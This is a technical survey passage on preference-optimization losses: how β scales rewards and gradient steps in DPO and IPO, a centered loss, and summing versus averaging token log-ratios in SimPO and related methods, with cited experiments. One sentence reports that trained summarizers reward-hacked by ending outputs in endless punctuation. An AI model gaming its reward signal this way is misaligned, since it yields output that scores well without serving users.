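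## Changing β in DPO: the scale of rewards and the size of updates

DPO has no zero point, but β still does two jobs in it. It sets how much noise the loss assumes in the labels, which affects the best policy. It also multiplies every gradient, which affects how fast training approaches that policy. To keep these apart, write Δ for the margin before β multiplies it. With ℓ again standing for the plain log-ratio to the reference policy,

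Δ = ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻ and m = βΔ

so the DPO loss for a pair is log(1 + e^(−βΔ)).

### Rewards, penalties and noisy labels

The KL-regularized optimum depends on the rewards only through r(x, y)/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β. A reinforcement learning method that divides rewards by their standard deviation therefore also changes the effective penalty.

Noise in the raters' labels introduces a second scale. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes the Bradley–Terry probability as σ((r⁺ − r⁻)/ν), where ν is large if raters often err. For a penalty coefficient β₀, the optimal policy satisfies r⁺ − r⁻ = β₀Δ. Substituting this gives σ((β₀/ν)Δ), so the β in DPO's loss is β₀/ν. A penalty of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1 gives the same loss as a penalty of 0.2 with a noise scale of 2, and preference data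 cannot distinguish the two cases. The usual derivation sets ν to 1, so β appears to be only the penalty coefficient.

The labels can determine only the product βΔ. If raters prefer the chosen response in 10 out of 11 comparisons, the loss is lowest at βΔ = log 10, or about 2.3. With β = 0.1 this means Δ = 23, and with β = 0.01 it means Δ = 230. A smaller β therefore means a larger departure from the reference policy at the minimum, which is why people usually treat β as how strongly the policy is held to the reference.

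This estimate depends on the raters' errors. Suppose a rater always prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give a total logistic loss of 0.75 over the three pairs. Doubling the rewards lowers it to 0.27, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to less than 0.0001. Every increase in scale makes the labels more likely, so no finite scale is best. The same happens in training whenever a model can rank all its training pairs correctly, because it can then keep lowering the loss by enlarging the margins.

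### IPO and its finite target

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that the KL penalty fails when raters always prefer one response to another. Bradley–Terry then requires an infinite gap in reward, so the optimal policy gives the losing response a probability of zero for any β, however large.

The problem can arise even when raters are not perfectly consistent. A response that wins 80% of comparisons in the long run still has about a half chance of winning all of the first three. With a single label per pair, the observed share is always 0% or 100%. Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage RLHF is less affected because its reward function, which people usually regularize, never reaches the infinite values that would fit such labels best. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward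 function.

Their alternative, IPO, comes from an objective that uses the probability of being preferred, which can't exceed 1, in place of an unbounded reward. Its loss for a pair is

(Δ − 1/(2β))²

The target margin is 1/(2β), or 5 when β is 0.1 and 50 when β is 0.01. The factor of 2 appears because each label enters the derivation twice, once with the winner listed first and a target of 1/β, and once with the loser listed first and a target of 0. The average of (Δ − 1/β)² and Δ² is smallest halfway between the two targets, at 1/(2β).

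The difference from DPO grows as the labels become more consistent. If a share q of the labels favours one response, DPO's best margin is log(q/(1 − q))/β and IPO's is (2q − 1)/(2β):

| Share of labels favouring the response | Best Δ under DPO | Best Δ under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39/β | 0.30/β |
| 99% | 4.60/β | 0.49/β |
| 100% | No finite value | 0.50/β |

Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and raters always prefer the first. IPO's optimal policy gives the first response a probability of 51% when β is 10, 62% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 0.1. Under DPO the probability goes to 100% in all three cases. Azar and colleagues also trained small policies over three responses for 18,000 steps, with one label per pair and no contradictions among the labels. DPO put all the probability on the top response at every β they tried,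 while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when β was larger.

IPO's finite target limits only the margin, so IPO, like DPO, still leaves the levels of the two probabilities free. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also makes this point.

The target can also be too small to reverse a ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rewrites the loss to show that the trained model's log-ratio between the two responses should equal the reference policy's log-ratio plus 1/(2β). If the reference policy's log-probability is 20 lower for the chosen response than for the rejected one, and β is 0.1, the loss reaches zero when the trained model's log-probability for the chosen response is still 15 lower.

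Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, compared the two losses by training a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarize Reddit posts. A judge model compared its summaries with those of the starting checkpoint. The summaries improved at a similar rate under both losses at first. Under the logistic loss, their quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the gains under the squared loss lasted. In the last batch, Δ averaged about 73 under the logistic loss and 4.7 under the squared loss.

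Agarwal and colleagues attribute the collapse to the logistic loss's low curvature at large margins. Raising m from 7 to 8 lowers the loss by only 0.0006, so a policy with nearly the lowest possible loss can still have margins far from the best. Their bound on the distance from the ideal policy gets worse as the curvature shrinks. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere.

The experiment used one model and three values of β, and stopping at the logistic loss's peak would have avoided the collapse. When Gorbatovski and colleagues compared IPO and DPO with tuned settings for both, the two finished within 1.4 points of each other on every model in the table. So a finite target seems to protect mainly against training for too long.

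### Why a trainable loss needs a scale

Because the labels often contain little information about scale, a loss that ignores the scale of the margin might seem suitable, but its gradient would be zero almost everywhere. Suppose the loss f satisfies f(a·m) = f(m) for every a > 0, and take any two positive margins, m₁ and m₂. Setting a = m₂/m₁ gives f(m₂) = f(m₁), so f has a single value for all positive margins. The same argument gives a single value for all negative margins. The loss can therefore depend only on the sign of the margin, as a count of wrongly ranked pairs does, and its gradient is zero except possibly at a margin of zero, where the loss may jump.

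A weaker requirement is that rescaling the margin should leave the loss's derivative unchanged, even if the loss itself changes. By the same argument, the derivative then depends only on the sign of the margin. One example is the linear loss −m, whose derivative is always −1. Its gradient keeps the same direction and size at every scale, but the loss falls without limit as the margin grows. Another is the hinge max(0, −m), which has a nonzero derivative only on wrongly ranked pairs. It is already at its minimum when the model equals the reference policy, so training from there cannot reduce it.

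Even when some labels favour one response and some the other, the average of any continuous loss of this kind is a straight line on each side of zero. Its best margin is therefore either zero or infinite, except in exact ties. A loss that depends on a single margin needs its own scale to have a finite, nonzero target, and β supplies that scale in DPO and IPO.

The argument assumes that the loss is computed on each margin separately. A loss that instead divides each margin by the spread of margins in its batch doesn't depend on their common scale and still has a gradient.

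### When a smaller β moves the policy less

The derivative of DPO's loss with respect to Δ is

−β · σ(−βΔ)

The β inside σ sets how quickly the push weakens as the margin grows, and the β in front scales the whole push, which is β/2 at the start of training, when Δ is zero. Under plain gradient descent, cutting β to a tenth therefore cuts the first step to a tenth, as cutting the learning rate to a tenth would. Kruzhilov shows that any loss of the form −log F(βΔ) has the same factor of β in front, even when the link function F isn't logistic.

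IPO shows how much this factor depends on the way people write a loss. Besides the form above, the literature contains at least three others, one of them in a survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024):

| Form of the IPO loss | Source | Target for Δ | Derivative at Δ = 0 | The same, at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Δ − 1/(2β))² | Gorbatovski and colleagues | 1/(2β) | −1/β | −100 |
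| β(Δ − 1/(2β))² | Azar and colleagues | 1/(2β) | −1 | −1 |
| (βΔ − ½)² | *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback* | 1/(2β) | −β | −0.01 |
| (βΔ − 1)² | Tang and colleagues | 1/β | −2β | −0.02 |

The first three forms have the same minimizer, but at β = 0.01 and the same learning rate, the first step of plain gradient descent is 10,000 times as large with the first form as with the third. Lowering β makes the early steps larger with the first form and smaller with the third.

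Kruzhilov measured the effect by training Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter chat model, with DPO on about 36,000 human-labelled pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with the same learning rate for every β and five random seeds for each. Across a twentyfold range of β, from 0.0005 to 0.01, the size of the initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2%, as the formula predicts.

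If β acted only as a restraint, the smallest value would have produced the largest departure from the reference policy. Instead, the final KL divergence per token was 0.04 at β = 0.0005, 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. A denser sweep with one to five seeds per value shows the whole curve:

| β | KL per token | Mean Δ | β × mean Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0.03 |
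| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 0.24 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 0.38 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 3.69 |

*Selected values, on held-out data*

The policy moves furthest at an intermediate β, although the product βΔ, which determines the loss, increases with every row of the table. People usually choose β between about 0.01 and 0.2, and over that range a larger β kept the policy closer to the reference. The opposite, unexpected effect occurred only at smaller values, at least with this learning rate.

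### The dead zone and the peak

Kruzhilov explains the curve with a simple model of when training stops. Suppose that updates on a pair become negligible once the derivative's size falls below some threshold τ. This threshold stands for everything that can end progress: random variation between batches, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Training on the pair then stops when

β · σ(−βΔ) = τ

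Since σ(−βΔ) is 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)), solving for the margin gives

Δ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

The derivative is largest at the start of training, where it equals β/2. If β is at most 2τ, the derivative starts at or below the threshold τ, and the model stays near the reference policy. Kruzhilov calls this range of β the *dead zone*.

Above the dead zone, two effects compete. Raising β strengthens the gradient, but it also makes the gradient fade at a smaller margin. To find the peak, let v = β/τ − 1, so that Δ* = log v / (τ(1 + v)). Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

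log v = 1 + 1/v

whose only solution is v ≈ 3.59. The peak is therefore at β ≈ 4.6τ, where Δ* is about 0.28/τ. For much larger β, Δ* shrinks roughly in proportion to log(β/τ)/β.

With τ = 0.0006, the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012, and the predicted margin peaks at 464 near β = 0.0028. It is 424 at β = 0.002 and 275 at β = 0.01. The observed average margins follow a similar curve but are only about a third as large. Kruzhilov treats the formula as an upper bound for a single pair and fits the height of the curve separately.

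The fit is weaker evidence than the match in shape suggests. The estimates of τ from the location of the peak and from the shape of the whole curve differ by only 6%, but both use the same sweep, and no independent measurement supports them. Training also had some effect inside the dead zone, where the KL divergence reached 0.35 per token at β = 0.001.

In this model, the position of the peak also depends on the learning rate. A larger learning rate turns the same derivative into a larger change in the margin, so it lowers τ. If the noise that a step has to overcome stays the same, doubling the learning rate halves τ and also halves the β at which the peak occurs.

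### Equal losses, different policies

DPO's loss depends on β and the margin Δ only through their product, so halving β and doubling Δ leaves the loss unchanged. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313. Comparing losses between runs with different β therefore doesn't show which model has moved further.

Kruzhilov produced such a case on UltraFeedback by giving one run half the β and twice the learning rate of another. From the end of the first epoch, their validation losses differed by at most about 0.005:

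| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Final validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| Final KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 48.6% | 62.4% |

*Averages over four seeds*

The model that stayed closer to the reference policy was much better, even though the two runs had matching loss curves. The losses matched because the product of β and the learning rate was the same in both runs. Δ grows at about the same rate in both runs at first, so βΔ rises faster in the run with the larger β. The growth of Δ then slows sooner in that run, and the other run catches up in βΔ by reaching a larger Δ.

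This catching up tends to happen, but not always. It also happened in a pair of runs on HelpSteer3 whose KL divergences differed by a factor of about 10. But on HH-RLHF, a dataset with noisier labels, the validation losses differed by up to 0.03 and the training losses remained different.

### Dividing the loss by β

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the DPO loss by β, after subtracting its starting value of log 2:

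(1/β) · log((1 + e^(−βΔ))/2)

This loss is called *centered softplus*, a name from earlier work on neural networks that used the same function for another purpose. For a fixed positive β, the change multiplies the loss by a positive constant and adds another constant, so it can't move the minimizer. The derivative becomes −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −½ for every β. After that, β affects only how quickly the derivative's magnitude shrinks as the margin grows.

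Subtracting log 2 has no effect on training, but it keeps the loss finite as β approaches zero. The loss becomes −Δ/2 in that limit and the hinge max(0, −Δ) as β grows without bound. These are the two kinds of loss whose derivative depends only on the sign of the margin, and raising β moves the loss from the first to the second. At β = 0, nothing in the loss limits the margin. Kruzhilov found runs with that setting less stable than any with a positive β and doesn't recommend it as a default.

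Under the same stopping model, the centered loss has no dead zone and no peak. Training stops at Δ* = (1/β) · log((1 − τ)/τ), so a smaller β always allows a larger margin. The centered loss also distinguishes runs that have the same DPO loss. For example, DPO's loss is the same for a margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02, but the centered loss is −38 for the first and −19 for the second. In one run at each β on UltraFeedback, the final training losses were −17.5 and −9.0.

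Since the centered loss is DPO's loss with a different multiplier, it shouldn't produce better models than DPO with a suitable learning rate. Under SGD, a centered run should match a DPO run if the centered run's learning rate is β times as large. The results fit this. On UltraFeedback, the centered loss had win rates of 49.4% and 63.4%, close to the 48.6% and 62.4% of the corresponding DPO runs. On HelpSteer3, with eight seeds, the averages were 55.5% for the centered loss and 54.7% for DPO, and the difference wasn't statistically significant on any benchmark.

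The benefit is therefore convenience, because someone can change β without also changing the step size, and can compare loss curves. Kruzhilov appears to have run all the published tests of the centered loss. These tests used models of up to four billion parameters and trained only a small set of added parameters.

### What AdamW and a retuned learning rate hide

Most people who train with DPO never encounter the dead zone because they use Adam or AdamW. In Adam's update, the factor of β in DPO's gradient has the same effect as replacing the small constant ε with ε/β, so the factor matters only when β is tiny.

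Kruzhilov estimates the β at which ε halves the size of a step. At the start of training, it was about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on HH-RLHF. Both values fell as the gradients grew during training. Even the β of 0.0003 that worked best for NCA in a comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues is well above both, although NCA is a different loss and they tested it on a different model.

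AdamW runs at extreme settings confirm that the effect returns. With Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, the policy learned clearly at a β of 0.001 but stayed near the reference when β was 10⁻⁶ or less. The KL divergence, which stayed near zero in those runs, is better evidence of this than the flat loss, because at such a small β a loss of log(1 + e^(−βΔ)) stays near log 2 even if the policy moves a long way. The estimated threshold doesn't fully explain the lack of learning. At β = 10⁻⁶ it implies initial steps about 60% of their full size, which seems too mild a reduction to stop learning. Part of the reason may be that the estimate uses the root-mean-square gradient, and most parameters have smaller gradients than that.

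Adam can't cancel β if the loss also contains a supervised term. In the earlier example of such a loss, halving β halves both ends of the range of λ in which the chosen response's probability rises and the rejected one's falls, with any optimizer.

Retuning the learning rate for each β also removes most of the effect under SGD. Gorbatovski and colleagues did something similar, trying at least six values of β with four learning rates. In a sweep over β at one fixed learning rate, a value can look worse only because the model was undertrained.

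### A β that changes during training

*β-DPO* (2024) replaces the fixed β with a β_dyn that adapts to the quality of the data and the difficulty of the examples. The loss is otherwise unchanged, so its derivative is −β_dyn · σ(−β_dyn · Δ). Raising β for some pairs makes their loss saturate at a smaller margin and gives them more weight at the start. For example, a pair with a β of 0.1 starts with twice the derivative of a pair with a β of 0.05. Adam can't cancel this difference, because it rescales the combined gradient by averages over many steps.

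Dividing each pair's loss by its own β would equalize the initial gradients with respect to the margin, but it can change the minimizer. Suppose one label for a pair favours A with a β of 0.1, and another favours B with a β of 0.05. The sum of the two DPO losses is lowest when the margin for A over B is about 8.4. After dividing each loss by its β, the sum is lowest at a margin of zero.

The right answer depends on why β changes. If a larger β means a more reliable label, the label for A should count for more, as it does in the ordinary loss. If β changes only to control how far the policy moves, the extra weight is a side effect.

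## Summing or averaging over tokens: SimPO and length-normalized DPO

Suppose a chosen response has 100 tokens and a rejected one has 300, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05 relative to the reference policy. DPO sums the per-token log-ratios, so the totals are 5 and 15, and their difference Δ is −10. With β = 0.1, the margin βΔ is −1, and the weight on the pair, σ(−βΔ), is about 0.73. If the loss averages over tokens instead, both log-ratios are 0.05, the margin is zero and the weight is 0.5.

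Training has changed the two responses equally per token, but summing gives the longer one three times the implicit reward. Under Bradley–Terry, that difference implies a 73% chance that a rater prefers the longer response. This matters when the chosen responses in a dataset tend to be longer. If the 300-token response is chosen in seven pairs out of ten, raising every token's log-probability by 0.05 lowers the average DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.613, although the model has learned nothing about which answers are better. With averaging, the loss stays at 0.693.

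Summing log-ratios over tokens can also favour shorter responses. If every token's log-ratio is −0.05, as can happen under likelihood displacement, the longer response has the lower score.

Dividing by length also changes how much each token counts in the update. DPO gives every token's gradient a weight of β · σ(−βΔ), or 0.073 in the example, with a plus sign for chosen tokens and a minus sign for rejected ones. The rejected response has three times as many tokens and so three times the total weight. Averaging gives each chosen token a weight of 0.0005 and each rejected token 0.00017, so each response's weights add up to 0.05. The ratio d⁺/d⁻, which matters for gradient entanglement, rises from 1 to 3.

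Averaging also gives long pairs less weight relative to short ones. At the same margin, a token in a pair of 1,000-token answers counts a tenth as much as a token in a pair of 100-token answers. *TAB-PO* (2026), which trains models to extract structured records from text, normalizes by length for this reason. Its outputs are long mostly because they contain many records, and without normalization the longest would dominate training even if their decisions were easy.

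### The averaging operator

Supervised fine-tuning usually averages its loss over tokens, whereas RLHF and DPO use the log-probability of the whole response. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, wanted to remove this mismatch and still derive the loss from an optimal policy, as Rafailov and colleagues had done for DPO. They define an operator F that turns a policy π into another policy:

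Fπ(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/|y|) / Z_F(x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in y, so the numerator is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Z_F(x) is the sum of these means over all responses, and in general it is finite only if responses have a maximum length.

Let T_R be the step that takes a reference policy to its KL-regularized optimum for a reward R, so that DPO's optimal policy is T_R π_ref. Grinsztajn and colleagues replace it with

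π̃ = F⁻¹ T_R F π_ref

This averages the reference policy, applies the reward, then undoes the averaging. Applying F to both sides gives Fπ̃ = T_R Fπ_ref, and taking logarithms gives

R(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log(π̃(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) combines the three normalizing sums. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels within a pair as before. For any loss function f of the margin, the result is

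f( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x))/|y⁺| − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))/|y⁻| ] )

With the logistic loss, this is length-normalized DPO, also called LN-DPO. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) gives the same formula and credits it to Ahrabian and colleagues.

Averaging is not a change of units, because it changes the optimal policy. Solving the reward equation for the policy gives

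π̃(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(|y| · (R(x, y)/β − log Z(x)))

The length now multiplies the reward. (Grinsztajn and colleagues write F⁻¹ as raising each probability to the power |y| and rescaling, which omits a factor that depends on length. This doesn't affect the loss, because its derivation needs only the equation without F⁻¹.) If all responses to a prompt had the same length L, averaging would only replace β with β/L. When lengths differ, no choice of β makes summing give the same policy as averaging. In an example with β = 1, two responses of one and three tokens are equally likely under the reference policy, and one has reward 1 while the other has reward 0.

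| Optimal probability of the better response | Short response is better | Long response is better |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| With averaging | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Under the usual formula the two columns are equal for every β.

Averaging also changes which shift leaves the loss unchanged. DPO's loss stays the same if the log-probabilities of both responses fall by 50. The averaged loss stays the same if both fall by 0.5 per token, which is 50 for a response of 100 tokens and 150 for one of 300. Both responses can therefore still lose probability without changing the loss.

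Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama-2-7B to summarize Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and versions of both that average over tokens. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the results. Averaging raised the best β from 0.1 to 3 for DPO and from 0.01 to 0.3 for IPO. Summaries in this dataset are a few dozen tokens long, so a 30-fold increase in β roughly offsets dividing by length.

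With averaging, the rewards rose more slowly, reached a higher peak and then settled at a similar level. The summaries were shorter at first but longer by the end of the second epoch. By then all four methods showed reward hacking, producing summaries that ended in endless punctuation, and averaging made this worse. Over the first one and a half epochs, the averaged versions had a higher reward at a given length, but this advantage depends on stopping early and on scoring with the same model that supplied the labels.

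### Annotators who prefer long answers

Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, gives a different reason to divide by length. Many datasets now use a language model as the annotator, and such models tend to prefer longer answers. Suppose the annotator's reward is

r_LM(x, y) = |y| · r*(x, y)

where r* is the quality per token that training should maximize. Setting r* equal to log π(y|x)/|y| and comparing two responses through σ(r*(x, y⁺) − r*(x, y⁻)) leads to a loss on average log-probabilities.

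The comparison is the weak step, because the labels come from r_LM, not r*. Suppose r* is 0.02 for a 100-token answer and 0.01 for a 300-token answer. The annotator's rewards r_LM are then 2 and 3, so it usually picks the longer answer, although the shorter one has the higher r*. A loss that fits these labels with average scores will learn to give the longer answer the higher average. Substituting log π(y|x)/|y| for r* in the annotator's reward gives r_LM = log π(y|x), so a faithful model of the labels would use the summed log-probability.

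In the post, Malladi calls the derivation hand-wavy and says that it works backwards from length normalization and that there is no reason to believe r* follows Bradley–Terry. Malladi also acknowledges that extra length may reflect useful information when the aim is helpfulness. So the argument makes normalization plausible as a rough correction but doesn't show that it removes the annotator's bias.

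### SimPO with and without the division

SimPO is the best-known loss that averages over tokens. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the plain log-probability, with no reference policy:

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

The constant γ is a target that the margin should exceed. Typical settings are 2 to 2.5 for β and 0.3 to 1.6 for γ. Meng and colleagues argue that the average log-probability is close to what guides generation. After DPO training, only about half the training pairs had a higher average log-probability for the chosen response than for the rejected one. The argument fits beam search better than ordinary sampling, because beam search can rank candidates by this average, while sampling picks one token at a time without computing the average.

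SimPO tests division by length in two setups. In the Base setup, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback pairs. In the Instruct setup, they started from a chat model and built pairs from the model's own answers. After publication, they also added the division to DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems.

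| Loss | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| SimPO without the division | 11.9 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| DPO with the division | 21.0 | 15.2 | 21.7 | 15.6 |

Without the division by length, SimPO produced long, repetitive text. Its answers were 22% to 26% longer in three of the four comparisons and 6% shorter in the fourth, which tested the Instruct model on AlpacaEval 2.

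SimPO depends on dividing by length because summed log-probabilities are roughly proportional to it. Take responses of 100 and 300 tokens in which every token has log-probability −1. Without the division, even with β at 0.1, the margin starts at −20 if the longer response is the chosen one and at +20 if the shorter one is. The model then learns mostly from pairs in which the longer response was chosen, because those get nearly full weight and pairs in which the shorter one was chosen get almost none. In DPO, all margins start at zero because the model starts as the reference policy.

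Measurements on the trained models fit this account. Without the division, chosen responses that were shorter than the rejected ones tended to end up with a lower average log-probability. Across held-out responses, the rank correlation between average log-probability and length was 0.82 for SimPO without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for ordinary SimPO. This correlation doesn't predict how much a model writes, though, since SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were longer than DPO's in three of four setups.

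Dividing by length clearly helped DPO only in the Base setup. Meng and colleagues attribute this to chosen responses often being longer than rejected ones in the Base data, while the two had similar lengths in the Instruct data. That explains why the division didn't help in the Instruct setup, but not why it lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 5 points. When both responses in a pair have the same length, averaging only lowers the effective β, and lowers it more for pairs with longer responses. The lower score may therefore come from this change in scale.

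*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) supports this suspicion. Its method gives tokens unequal weights, and adding length normalization hurt results on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper notes that the normalization effectively reduces β. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) corrects for this reduction by multiplying β by a typical response length from the training data, so the averaged and summed margins agree when both responses in a pair have that length.

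### Sampling, discounting and penalizing tokens

Other losses keep the sum but limit the effect of length. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents SamPO, which randomly samples as many tokens from each response as the shorter one contains and sums their log-ratios. On average, the resulting margin equals the averaged margin times the shorter response's length, so SamPO resembles length-normalized DPO with β multiplied by that length for each pair. SamPO keeps some of the variation between tokens, which Lu and colleagues consider an advantage over averaging.

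*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduces LD-DPO, which leaves the log-probabilities of tokens up to the length of the shorter response unchanged and multiplies those of the remaining tokens by a factor α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 1 gives DPO, while α = 0 drops the longer response's extra tokens from the loss.

R-DPO, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a term for length to the margin. Meng and colleagues give its loss as

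−log σ( βΔ + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|) )

One way to derive it is to assume that labels follow a reward r but that the policy should maximize r minus a penalty of α per token. Then r equals the implicit reward plus α|y| plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

The next table applies each loss to the opening example and to the same pair with the labels swapped.

| Loss | Treatment of length | Weight if the short response wins | Weight if the long response wins |
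|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Sums all tokens | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Length-normalized DPO | Divides each sum by its length | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SamPO | Sums 100 random tokens from each response | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LD-DPO, α = 0.5 | Halves the log-ratios after the first 100 tokens | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | Adds 0.005 per token to the score | 0.88 | 0.12 |

R-DPO widens the gap between the two weights because it treats length as a known part of what raters reward. A win for the longer response is therefore expected and causes a small update, while a win for the shorter response causes a large one. The strength of this correction is hard to set. With α = 0.05, the value that Liu, Bai and colleagues used for R-DPO, the formula adds 10 to the margin when the chosen response is 200 tokens longer, so such a pair has almost no effect on training.

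The table also qualifies two explanations of why DPO makes models verbose. Lu and colleagues argue that a long chosen response gets an inflated reward and therefore contributes more to the gradient. But a higher reward for the chosen response lowers the weight on the pair, so the response can dominate the gradient only by having more tokens. Liu, Bai and colleagues rely on the loss's derivatives with respect to the probabilities of the two responses. These derivatives are largest for long responses, but that difference cancels in the parameter gradient, as it did in the argument about gradient imbalance.

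Lu and colleagues also have direct evidence that length matters. They took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was always longer than the rejected one and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tulu2-13B, a fine-tuned chat model, on each set and on the full dataset.

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
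| Chosen response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

*Mean score over five benchmarks; the starting model scored 49.7*

When the chosen responses were shorter, training with DPO left the model 9 points below its starting score. On IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, the model scored 6% with DPO and 34% with SamPO. The pairs in the two sets could differ in more than length, but training with SamPO on the same pairs didn't cause this collapse, so DPO's treatment of length is the likely cause.

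On the full data, they compared several losses with nearly the same settings for all:

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Five benchmarks | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.0 | 52.8 | 372 |
| Length-normalized DPO, rescaled by the mean length of the pair | 14.5 | 52.4 | 283 |
| R-DPO | 13.4 | 52.6 | 250 |
| SimPO | 7.8 | 50.5 | 336 |
| SamPO | 17.6 | 53.0 | 339 |

R-DPO and averaging shortened the answers most but did slightly worse than DPO on both measures of quality. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO scored 31.3 on AlpacaEval 2, close to SamPO's 32.0, so its poor result here may reflect its settings. SimPO can also make answers too short. On the HH-RLHF dialogues, a small model trained with SimPO wrote 15 tokens on average, compared with 250 after DPO and 113 after SamPO. In one example, the preferred reply offered to send some links, but the SimPO model replied only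 "Sure!" On Reddit summaries, SimPO won a third of its comparisons with the starting model, while DPO won 61%.

Liu, Bai and colleagues report that LD-DPO produced answers 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's and achieved better results than DPO and the other losses they tried. They suggest tuning α for each model, since too small a value would discard real preferences along with verbosity.

### Recent use of averaging

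Averaging is now an ordinary option in training. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, used the averaged DPO loss for all eight of its models. It describes DPO as inherently length-normalized, which is true of the averaged loss but not of the original.

Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, used the mean log-ratio with β = 5 to train a one-billion-parameter model for mathematics. The chosen solutions came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The context allowed up to 65,536 tokens, so summed margins could have depended heavily on length. For two solutions of 5,000 tokens each, β = 5 on the mean is equivalent to β = 0.001 on the sum, and for two of 500 tokens each, it is equivalent to β = 0.01.

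At that context length, the DPO stage raised accuracy by 1.9 to 5.7 points on three competition benchmarks and lowered it by 1.5 to 4.9 points on four others. Prignano and colleagues don't report a run with summed log-ratios, so the results can't show whether averaging helped. The report is better evidence of current practice than of what works best. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned DPO and SimPO separately, the two methods scored within 1.3 points of each other on all four models in the earlier table.

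Some newer methods combine averaging with a term that holds up the level of the probabilities. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, write π̄(y|x) for the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities and add this penalty to length-normalized DPO and to SimPO:

λ · [ log( (π̄(y⁺|x) + π̄(y⁻|x)) / (π̄_ref(y⁺|x) + π̄_ref(y⁻|x)) ) ]²

They call the resulting losses N-DPO and N-SimPO. If both geometric means fall by 10%, the averaged DPO loss doesn't change, but the penalty rises from zero to 0.011λ. With ordinary probabilities in place of the means, the longer response would have little effect because its probability is usually much smaller.

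The penalty is better understood as a limit on how far the typical token probability can drift than as a constraint on total probability. Im and colleagues motivate it by the fact that a model's probabilities must sum to one, but geometric means of token probabilities are not probabilities of responses and can sum to more than one. For example, two responses whose tokens each have probability 0.7 have geometric means that add up to 1.4.

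N-DPO limited displacement in practice, as chosen responses kept a similar likelihood throughout training on UltraFeedback. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks. N-DPO differs from DPO in both the averaging and the penalty, so its gains over DPO don't measure the effect of averaging alone.

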